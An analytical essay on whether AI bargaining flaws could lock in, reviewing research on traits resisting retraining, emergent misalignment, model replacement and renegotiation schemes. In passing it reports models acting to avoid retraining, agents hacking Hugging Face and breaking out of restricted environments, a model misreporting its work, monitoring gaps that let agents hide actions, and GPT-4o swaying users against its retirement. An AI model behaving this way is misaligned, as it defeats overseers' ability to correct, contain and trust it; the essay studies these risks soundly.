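A trait can resist correction in three ways. Further training may bring it back after retraining has removed it. It may survive only in situations that nobody tested, so the model wrongly appears corrected. Or the model may act to protect the trait, for example because it predicts the retraining and is disposed to avoid being changed. Researchers have found that models may act to avoid retraining, and that implanted behaviour can survive safety training.

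The lock-in argument requires only that a flaw last until nobody can correct it. A system that protects its traits would be the hardest to correct, but a flaw can also last by surviving in situations that developers don't test. If a system goes back to demanding 60 units only in a real crisis, its developer has no reason to retrain it beforehand and may have no chance to do so afterwards. A trait that returns after retraining is less of a problem while developers keep checking, because they can retrain the model again. It locks in only if it returns after the last check. Even a trait that does not resist correction would lock in if the developer had already lost control of the system.

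### The pull of pretraining

A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Later stages reinforce the answers that people or other models prefer. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that pretraining influences a model most because it uses so much more data. They compare the model to two springs joined end to end, a stiff one (pretraining) and a weak one (fine-tuning). Pulling on the pair stretches the weak spring far more than the stiff one, so further training should disturb fine-tuned behaviour far more than pretrained behaviour.

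To test this, they fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved each at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions to imitate earlier ones produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes wide (0.2268 against 0.3229) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

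In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers to dangerous questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples behaved better at first, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which they interpret as the model settling near its pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

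If a model picks up a fairness standard for bargaining from the vast amount of human writing in its pretraining data, this theory implies that a small correction might wear off during later training. If the model instead becomes spiteful during a late round of competitive training, the theory predicts that developers can remove the spite easily. The theory gives no reason to expect a model to revert without further training. The evidence for reversion is also less direct than the spring analogy suggests. The second experiment trained models on bad behaviour, so they may have deteriorated partly because they learned from the new examples.

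Developers may also be able to limit the effect. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and links the reversion mainly to training examples that differ sharply from what the corrected model would output. Developers could look for such examples before using a new dataset.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers more direct evidence that early differences can last. It compares models that were pretrained on different amounts of text about good and bad AI behaviour and then received identical later training. The model pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a model with ordinary pretraining data. But a model pretrained on extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up below 34 per cent, perhaps because early exposure makes bad behaviour easier for later training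 to target. Other ways of adding such text did cause a lasting increase in misaligned answers.

### Values that nothing pushed against

Values can also persist because later training never challenges them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during training. Supervised fine-tuning set the models' positions quickly. In one Llama model fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of the training.

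The next stage usually trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training on two popular datasets mostly left the models' positions unchanged, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that positions changed little because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differed mainly in style, so they wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it.

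When these pairs favoured immigration, one common training method raised support for it by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way. When the pairs favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards it. Another method barely changed the model in either direction, because it penalises any departure from the starting point. Reducing the penalty allowed more change. The stability of the models' values therefore depended on choices that developers control.

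A fairness standard could also appear to resist correction when the training had given the model no reason to change it. This would happen if a developer corrected the model using only symmetric cases, where the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree.

The subject of later training also matters. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studied models that had acquired compassion for animals in *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model is trained on documents chosen to give it certain knowledge or values. Later training in general helpfulness weakened this compassion, while training in coding preserved it. The result held across two datasets and two training methods. A bargaining disposition might likewise survive years of technical training and then change during a round of customer service training.

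### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that a small amount of contrary data can override an early motive. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of egalitarian rules, and others on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They trained the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material.

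The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same crew, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted. The charter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the most profitable crew 92 per cent of the time. In another version, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with decisions that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the most profitable crew 46 per cent of the time.

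In conversation, however, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then chose the profitable crew anyway. Asking a model what it thinks is fair would therefore be a poor way to test whether a correction had worked.

With no contrary examples, the charter model kept following the charter even as doing so meant giving up more. After the 164 contrary examples, it abandoned the charter more often as the sacrifice grew. This matters for tests of bargaining, where being fair means giving up more when the stakes are higher. A model that splits small sums fairly after a correction might not do the same with large ones.

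The experiment is only limited evidence that developers can fix a finished system. The contrary examples were part of the same fine-tuning that taught the model its task, so they competed with a motive that had not yet guided much behaviour. Most conditions had only one training run, and the main task was simple and fictional. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a disposition will last just because a model acquired it early or from a great deal of text.

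### How quickly emergent misalignment goes away

Training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

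Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and then tried to reverse it. They took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1 per cent of its answers to a set of 44 test questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. The paper gives varying counts, between 120 and 200, for the number of examples needed to suppress the misalignment caused by the original 6,000.

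They also looked for the cause inside the network. Pretraining seems to give a model many personas, including unpleasant ones. Training on insecure code strengthened internal features linked to toxic or sarcastic characters, and weakening one of these features made the model behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four openly available models and brought misalignment almost back to its original rate.

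This approach can fail if the model can still produce the same behaviour in another way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to discourage such features with a penalty during training. The model had become misaligned despite it by the second pass through the data, whereas completely blocking the relevant internal direction still worked after a second pass.

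A bad bargaining disposition may be harder to reverse than emergent misalignment. GPT-4o was well behaved before it learned to write insecure code, so the correction restored a pattern that much more training had already established, which should be easy according to Ji and colleagues' theory. A model with an awkward fairness standard may have no better standard to return to, so a developer would have to teach it one. Wang and colleagues also warn that their result applies to the type of misalignment they studied and does not show that light fine-tuning can fix every bad behaviour.

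### Corrections that work only on familiar tests

Even this correction was less complete than it appeared on the main test. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The health advice had apparently suppressed the general bad behaviour but left more of the habit that caused it in place.

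Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether traces of misalignment survive later corrective training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The corrected model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. In a context that resembled the insecure-code training, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in either case.

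The gap was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples from the start. When insecure code made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on standard questions, but 22.3 per cent of the time in contexts that resembled the insecure code. Training on good examples afterwards therefore worked better than mixing them in, but neither method eliminated the misaligned answers.

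This is the best evidence that a trait can survive correction in contexts nobody has tested. At a rate of 0.41 per cent, even a tester who had found the right kind of context would need about 730 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one bad answer. A tester who had not found it might conclude that the correction was complete. A rare bad answer may be tolerable in a chatbot, but in a system that negotiates a truce, one could be enough to start a war.

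In the experiment, the misalignment returned in contexts that resembled the original training. This does not show that high stakes bring old behaviour back, because a novel crisis might resemble the correction more closely, or resemble neither. If a system learned its aggressive demands in simulated crises and was corrected in everyday negotiations, a real crisis would probably be a dangerous context. If it learned them in everyday negotiations, a crisis might be no more dangerous than any other unfamiliar situation.

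### Automated correction

Correction may also come to require far fewer resources. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each for about half an hour on a single chip, and kept improving the ones that scored well.

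The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the gains also appeared in longer simulated conversations, and the chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

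These results count against the idea that faults in a model's character are generally hard to correct. But the agents reduced the faults without eliminating them. In comparison runs on sycophancy, they closed roughly a quarter to a third of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the faults might return.

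The agents also depended on good tests. When they worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare fault may have no benchmark at all, which leaves automated researchers with no score to improve. A tendency to make incompatible demands in an unprecedented crisis could easily be such a fault. Someone would have to anticipate it and build several different tests before agents could correct it.

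### A direct test with bargaining traits

A brief search found no study that trained a model to follow a fairness standard or respond to threats in a particular way and then tried to remove that behavior. The nearest work uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to play as either a self-interested or a moral agent. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce selfish and moral players, extending earlier work by Tennant and colleagues. They reportedly also trained a selfish agent to unlearn its strategy, which would be the closest test so far. But the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a bargaining problem, so unlearning selfishness there is weak evidence about whether a model can unlearn a claim to a larger share.

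Researchers could adapt the experiment by Baines and colleagues to test bargaining policies directly. They could train some models to follow the Nash solution and others to follow Kalai–Smorodinsky, using problems in which the two recommend different shares, as in the earlier computing example. They could also train another set of models to respond to threats in opposite ways, such as retaliating once or retaliating for ever.

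Some groups of models would learn these traits from documents in midtraining, others from examples in fine-tuning, and others from rewards in late reinforcement learning. Before any correction, all groups should follow their rules equally often, perhaps in 90 per cent of ordinary games. Otherwise, a barely learned trait would look like one that was easy to correct.

Every model would then receive the same correction budget, such as 150, 1,500 or 10,000 examples of the opposite rule. The correction should be run in both directions. If models moved from Kalai–Smorodinsky to Nash more easily than from Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky, regardless of when they had learned their rule, pretraining would probably have biased them towards Nash. Some of the corrected models should then be trained further on coding or general helpfulness to see whether the old rule returns.

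The final tests should be unlike the games used for correction. A model might have to divide electricity during a regional blackout or negotiate a truce between two states, where the parties have unequal prospects, its partner makes threats and there is no second round. Some tests should resemble the original training and others should not, because Dubiński and colleagues' findings suggest that this resemblance affects which dispositions survive correction. The researchers should record both what a model demands and what it calls fair, and should vary how much it loses by sticking to its rule. They would need several training runs for each condition and thousands of trials to detect rare lapses.

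Researchers would also need models that had never learned either rule. Without this comparison, they might mistake role-playing, which may have occurred in Payne's simulated crises, for the return of an old disposition. They could also pair the corrected models with one another and count the conflicts, because one model that went back to its old rule could be enough to cause a conflict with a partner that kept to the new one.

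If the corrected models followed their new rule as reliably in the unfamiliar crises as in ordinary games, even after further training, fears of lock-in would have to rest mainly on systems protecting their own traits or developers losing control of them. This experiment would not test either possibility. If old rules came back in crises only when models had learned them in midtraining, developers would have reason to examine bargaining behaviour before fine-tuning begins. If old rules came back regardless of when models had learned them, and larger correction budgets made little difference, the case for getting the rules right the first time would be much stronger.

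## Retraining and model replacement as ways to undo a bad policy

Developers already retrain models, patch the software around them and replace them with new versions, often within months, so they can correct their systems without waiting for experiments on bargaining traits. A critic of the lock-in argument can therefore say that developers do not have to get bargaining right the first time, because if one version demands too much or retaliates too readily, they can fix the next one.

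### How quickly developers replace and withdraw models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, so some leads would be longer if it counted only clear improvements.

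Models stay in use long after they lose the lead. GPT-5 led for 61 days, but OpenAI plans to offer it to software developers until December 2026, 16 months after its release. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o will be about 29 months old when OpenAI shuts it down in January 2027. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though it can give less for safety reasons. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

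Even so, faster replacement could make a large difference. Suppose a flawed system has a 1 per cent chance each month of entering a catastrophic dispute. Over 29 months, the risk is about 25 per cent. If the developer replaces the system after two months with one that lacks the flaw, the risk falls to about 2 per cent.

Developers have also paused work on systems that worried them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks (Fortune, 2026) and introduced security controls that increased the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20 per cent. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after blocking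 internet access and having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cancelled its October release after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said it did so because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months later. It accepted this delay while competing closely with Anthropic, so commercial pressure does not always stop a developer from withholding a model.

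This record is reassuring about bargaining only if someone notices a fault before it matters, someone with authority wants to fix it, the fix works, and the harm has not already happened.

### Faults that appear only in a crisis

If a chatbot insults its users, its developer will soon hear about it, but a system that makes ruinous demands only in disputes between states may give no warning. If such disputes arise once a decade and a developer replaces its model every 16 months, seven models in a row could be replaced without facing one.

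Replacement alone would not make the developer's systems safer. If each new model has an independent one-in-five chance of having the fault, the model in service when a crisis comes also has a one-in-five chance of having it, however often the developer releases a new one. Frequent replacement keeps any particular fault from lasting, which is a good answer to the claim of lock-in, but it lowers the risk of conflict only if the developer knows which faults to look for.

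Simulated crises could provide some of the missing evidence. But when OpenAI restored limited internal access to a model it had paused, it said that deployment reveals behaviour that earlier tests miss, as IT Brief New Zealand reported. Gradual deployment lets a developer find such behaviour while few people depend on the system. This works well for faults that appear in everyday tasks, but less well for faults that appear only in war, because a developer cannot expose a system to its first war gradually.

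Systems may also recognise that a crisis is simulated, and might then bargain differently than they would in a real one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, which describes greater awareness of being tested.

Monitoring real use has gaps too. In October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began a broad review in July. OpenAI probably missed at least some of that activity when it happened.

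Developers also can't count on a system to learn from its own bad encounters. Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly and saw little evidence that they improved with experience (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). For now, correcting a bad policy depends mostly on the people who train the next version.

### Faults that benefit the developer

OpenAI had its own reasons to fix GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers do not want a system that exceeds its authority and misreports its work. But they may be pleased with a system that bargains hard. In the earlier example, where one rival in ten had committed to 60, always demanding 60 earned more than accommodating, and the system's developer would see nine profitable negotiations for every fight.

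The developer might still decide that the fights are too dangerous, but it may not suffer all the harm they cause. In the 100-unit game, a fight destroys only what the two sides were dividing, whereas a real war would also harm people who had no part in the negotiation. A developer that ignores the harm to those people will tolerate a more aggressive policy than the public would.

Users can also resist a correction. Many fought to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI moved to retire it. Terre, a critic quoted by VentureBeat, saw the campaign as evidence of a flaw in the model, which he thought had become so good at pleasing people that it influenced them to oppose its retirement. A ministry whose system had won favourable terms for years would have a more concrete reason to object. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o anyway, so opposition from loyal users does not necessarily prevent a model's retirement.

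A developer that wants to soften its system's bargaining policy may also hesitate because its rivals would gain from the change. The two sides might overcome this by agreeing to revise their policies together, but neither could bring about that joint change just by retraining its own model.

### Partial fixes and copies out of reach

Retraining experiments have not established how completely a correction would remove a bargaining trait, especially in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work. According to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, its replacement, GPT-6.2, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit obstacles that it knew about. A replacement can apparently be good enough to release and still have a related fault. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a fix has worked.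 OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Retraining or replacing a model fixes only the copies the developer controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), anyone with enough hardware can keep running the old version. According to Epoch AI, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A bad policy could therefore survive in a system only slightly less capable than the best closed models.

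This problem shrinks as the old copy falls further behind newer systems, and its new owners can also retrain it. It is most serious when an owner likes the flaw, or when a system several months behind can still do enormous damage.

### Harm that comes before the correction

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, but it paused training in the summer only after the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face. A pause can help prevent further attacks but cannot undo one that has already happened. In bargaining, a system might cause a catastrophe with a single act, such as starting a war or handing its role to a successor that nobody can recall. In the 100-unit game, retraining both sides after a fight would not bring back the 80 units they destroyed.

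Some commitments would also remain in force after the developer corrected the system that made them. Suppose A hands control of its weapons to an automatic device that will fire unless A receives 60 units. Retraining could change A so that it would no longer make this demand, but it would not disarm the device. The developer would have had to act before A set up the device.

### Why developers might give up the power to cancel

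A developer's power to correct its system also affects how rivals bargain. Suppose A has committed to 60, but its developer may step in to prevent a fight. B can accept 40, or it can demand 60 itself and wait to see what A's developer does. If the developer cancels A's commitment and gives way with probability *r*, holding out is worth

60*r* + 10(1 − *r*) = 10 + 50*r*

to B. This is more than 40 when *r* is above 0.6. If B thinks A's developer will very probably step in, it has no reason to yield, so A gains little by committing in the first place.

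This supports the critics as long as people remain visibly in charge and are willing to intervene. The power to intervene is not enough if they are unlikely to use it. At *r* = 0.5, B can expect only 35 from holding out, so it yields and A still gains from its commitment. The power to cancel also doesn't guarantee peace, because B might estimate *r* at 0.7 and hold out when A's developer was never going to give way.

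The same calculation gives developers a motive to give up control. Making A's demand for 60 impossible to cancel is equivalent to committing in the original game, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting a committed rival is below one in four. Schelling's house buyer used the same tactic. A company might run a system on hardware that the company cannot shut down, and a state might pass a law that forbids officials to intervene.

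Developers would also have good reasons not to give an agent authority that nobody can revoke. A developer whose agents have recently broken out of their test environments should be reluctant to do so, and it may not need to, because a commitment has to last only as long as the dispute. If a negotiation takes a week and retraining takes a month, a developer can make a demand credible by giving up its power to intervene for that week. It can then change the policy before the next negotiation.

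Temporary commitments would weaken the case for lasting lock-in, but they would not prevent a war during the week when no one could intervene. Disputes over territory or military power could also last for decades, and a commitment would have to last as long to be equally useful.

### Checking with overseers before acting

Overseers could correct a bad policy in time if the system always consulted them before doing anything irreversible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last post in the sequence by Clifton and colleagues, examines this possibility for intent-aligned systems. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must combine to cause an accident.

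Such systems would start a conflict that their overseers would not endorse only if a system lacked some ability it needs to cooperate, or misunderstood what its overseers want, and consultation also failed to prevent the conflict. The system might misunderstand how bad the overseers think a particular war would be, or how they would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem.

Consultation could prevent most disasters, because a disaster requires both that the system misjudge a dispute and that its overseers fail to correct it. Suppose a system misjudges one serious dispute in ten, and its overseers catch nine of every ten mistakes when it asks them. If it can always ask, 1 per cent of disputes end in unendorsed conflict. If half of its mistakes occur in crises where it cannot ask, this rises to 5.5 per cent. Multiplying the two average failure rates could therefore make the system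 look much safer than it is, because the same crisis may both cause the mistake and prevent consultation.

The overseers may be dead or out of reach, or the system may have too little time to ask them. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI systems serving people with conflicting aims would act far too quickly for any human process to settle the conflict. A fast system could still wait for an answer, but waiting is dangerous when a rival would use the delay to attack or make a commitment.

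Overseers who do reply may give a bad answer, since they may know little about bargaining and depend on advice from the system asking for permission or from another AI. Clifton and colleagues therefore want research on how to keep AI-assisted deliberation about bargaining from being corrupted. They also judge endorsement as of when the developer deployed the system, so an overseer's approval during a crisis does not settle whether the conflict was endorsed.

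A system might also fail to recognise that it has reached a decision worth asking about. If it gives in to a commitment it has worked out for itself, as in Kokotajlo's account, the crucial step is reasoning, so there is no visible act for anyone to approve. Clifton and colleagues suggest that overseers might need to keep a system from some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences. They propose a manual to help overseers train systems to avoid these failures.

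Consultation also has the same weakness in bargaining as any other power to cancel. If A must ask its overseers before carrying out a threat, B may expect them to refuse. A developer that wants B to believe the threat then has a motive to remove the requirement.

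## Renegotiation and conditional commitments as ways out

Retraining by one developer changes only one side of a dispute. But when two commitments clash, both sides lose, so both have a reason to change the outcome together. A critic of the lock-in argument can therefore ask why capable agents would carry out such commitments when they could cancel them by agreement, or write them so that a clash never ends in a fight.

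### How renegotiation weakens a commitment

Economists who work on contract theory, the study of binding agreements, often treat renegotiation as a threat to credibility. A contract may bind someone to a wasteful act because the prospect of that act influences an outsider. But when the act is due, everyone who signed may prefer to cancel, and an outsider who foresees this will ignore the contract.

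Renegotiation can undo the commitment of Schelling's house buyer, who values a house at $20,000 and has bet a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for it. Suppose the seller holds out for $18,000. The third party collects nothing if the sale falls through, so the buyer can offer him $500 to cancel the bet. If he accepts, the buyer can pay the $18,000 and still come out $1,500 ahead. A seller who expects this has no reason to accept $16,000. The bet works only if the buyer cannot reach the third party or the third party has his own reasons to refuse.

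The same reasoning can make commitments ineffective in the 100-unit game. Suppose both systems know that if their commitments clash, they will renegotiate and split the resource evenly. A system that faces a demand for 60 then gets 50 by making the same demand and only 40 by yielding, so it doesn't yield. Both commit and each ends up with 50, so neither gains by committing.

But the two sides must agree on the terms of the new deal, which is a bargaining problem much like the one they just failed to solve. Both must also remain able to cancel, but each has a motive to give up that ability, the same motive developers have for giving up their power to intervene.

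### Softening a conflict without lowering the demands

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) lets all sides agree to change the game they are playing without either side having to demand less. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formally introduced the idea in 2022. In their setting, people send representatives to play a game for them and can agree to give those representatives goals different from their own. If every outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome of the old one, all sides can agree to switch without predicting how the representatives will play or agreeing on who would have won. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that the representatives never choose an action when some alternative does better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same strategic structure in the same way.

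*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) applies these assumptions to a dispute that needs no representatives. Melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. If both expect to win, no fixed settlement will satisfy both. They agree instead that each will write "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper. They then reveal the papers at the same time and do whatever they agreed in advance for that combination.

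| What the countries choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

The agreement turns every payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, which does not fit this formula.) The countries can produce the −4 by tossing a coin to choose between war and joint control. They produce the higher payoffs partly through outcomes they would never otherwise reach, such as letting one country control the whole seaway.

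The agreement reduces the possible gain and loss from choosing "navy" in the same proportion. Without the agreement, a country that chooses "navy" gains 3 if the other announces and loses 10 if the other also chooses "navy". With the agreement, it gains 1.8 or loses 6. Each country should therefore write down whatever it would have done without the agreement. Making war less costly without also reducing the gain would have encouraged both countries to send their navies.

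Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in this justification, and DiGiovanni restates it. Both sides prefer the new game to the old one, but one of them might do even better under a third arrangement. For instance, a country might send its navy before anyone can propose exchanging papers.

The method also needs some spare value. In the 100-unit game, every peaceful outcome already divides all 100 units, so there is nothing left to improve those outcomes. Making the fight less damaging without also improving them would change the balance between boldness and caution. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study agents that can also destroy some of their own gains, pay each other or bet with outsiders. Their results imply that betting with outsiders would help here, but destroying gains or paying each other would not.

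A and B would agree never to fight. If their demands clashed, they would keep 10 units each and give the other 80 to an outsider who had bought the right to them beforehand. In the equilibrium where each side commits a quarter of the time, demands clash one time in sixteen, so that right is worth 5 units. A and B split the 5 and average 50 each, up from 47.5. Neither has a new reason to demand more, because a clash still leaves each with 10.

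The scheme fails if the outsider can influence the dispute, or if A and B can first make commitments that raise the chance of a clash and therefore the price. It also assumes that whatever is in dispute is transferable. An outsider could buy a claim on computing power, but two rival states may be unwilling to give a third party most of a contested territory.

### Deflecting threats

A surrogate goal makes conflict less harmful by changing what a threat would destroy. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. In the earlier example, A's successor minds losing a worthless file slightly more than it minds an attack on A's hospitals.

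DiGiovanni explains why a rival would go along with this. Suppose B would lose 10 units by carrying out a threat against the file. Suppose also that A gives in to this threat exactly as often as it would to a threat against the hospitals that would lose B slightly more than 10. B can then win the same concessions while risking a slightly smaller loss by threatening the file. If B doubts that A will respond this way, A can widen the gap between the two losses to compensate B for the risk.

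For this to work, A only has to respond to threats as if it cared about the file. But B may find it easier to verify that A's goals have changed than to verify how A would respond to threats it has never received.

### Programs that read each other

Agents that can inspect each other's code can make more precise agreements. In the standard example, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, neither gains by changing it. Theorists have proved that conditional commitments of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what the others cannot stop it from getting. But this result doesn't determine which of the many possible outcomes the agents should choose.

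Conditional programs could also help when private information would otherwise lead to conflict. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that can prove its army is strong only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. The country refuses, so its rival underestimates the army and goes to war. A conditional program could reveal the information only to a rival whose own program binds it to a peaceful settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that current systems cannot do this.

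A *renegotiation program* uses the same transparency to deal with incompatible demands. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
if the other side has no renegotiation program:
    follow my original policy
else:
    work out what our original policies would do to each other
    if that outcome is wasteful and we propose the same improvement:
        carry out my part of the improvement
    else:
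        follow my original policy
```

DiGiovanni applies this to the earlier dispute over a successor's values, in which B threatens to trigger a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, A still demands a 50 per cent share and B still demands 80 per cent. When these demands clash, both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, and because the proposals match, both sides do so. A struggle for control is not a good outcome, but both systems prefer it to the device being triggered.

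The renegotiation clause is a serious challenge to the lock-in argument. A system could keep a mistaken demand forever and still avoid the worst result if its policy and its rival's both contained the clause.

The milder outcome must be better by both systems' values. Suppose a clash in the 100-unit game gave each side 40 instead of 10. The spiteful system that subtracts 0.6 times its rival's share would value this at 16, compared with 4 for a fight, so it would agree. A system that subtracted more than its rival's whole share would rather fight, because its rival's extra 30 would subtract more value than its own extra 30 added.

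### When each agent would choose to take part

Even if an arrangement helps everyone, each agent may fear that joining will weaken its own position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when each agent would join anyway. The paper allows agents to hold mistaken beliefs about each other's programs, so its result does not depend on those beliefs being correct.

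In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, and the second slot reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth nothing. Each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way, so the employers don't meet. The assistants could instead fall back on the third slot whenever they insist on different ones.

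The third slot gives each employer exactly what they would have got by conceding completely. Offering this fallback therefore gives an assistant's counterpart no new reason to hold out, since holding out for it earns no more than conceding. The fallback also leaves the assistant no worse off, because it only replaces worse outcomes.

The main theorem generalises this. Under certain assumptions, each agent is at least as well off with a program that guarantees it the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no agent can gain without another losing. If 60 is the only demand that anyone can commit to in the 100-unit game, that lowest payoff is 40, so a clash would waste at most 20 units instead of 80.

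The value of this guarantee depends on how bad the worst efficient deal is. If a rival could demand all 100 units, the minimum would be zero, and the theorem would guarantee less than the 10 a player gets from a fight. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the bound is tight. In games where the players' interests partly conflict, there are always beliefs under which they get no more than the minimum.

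The proof assumes that agents submit their programs independently and can read each other's code exactly. It also assumes that an agent offers the fallback when it expects to do equally well either way. The most debatable assumption is that each agent is certain others won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

There is a reasonable argument for that assumption. Suppose A offers the fallback only to rivals that make the same demands they would have made without it. If B bargained harder because the fallback made that look safe, B would lose the fallback. In this way, a renegotiation program can avoid the weakness of a simple promise to back down.

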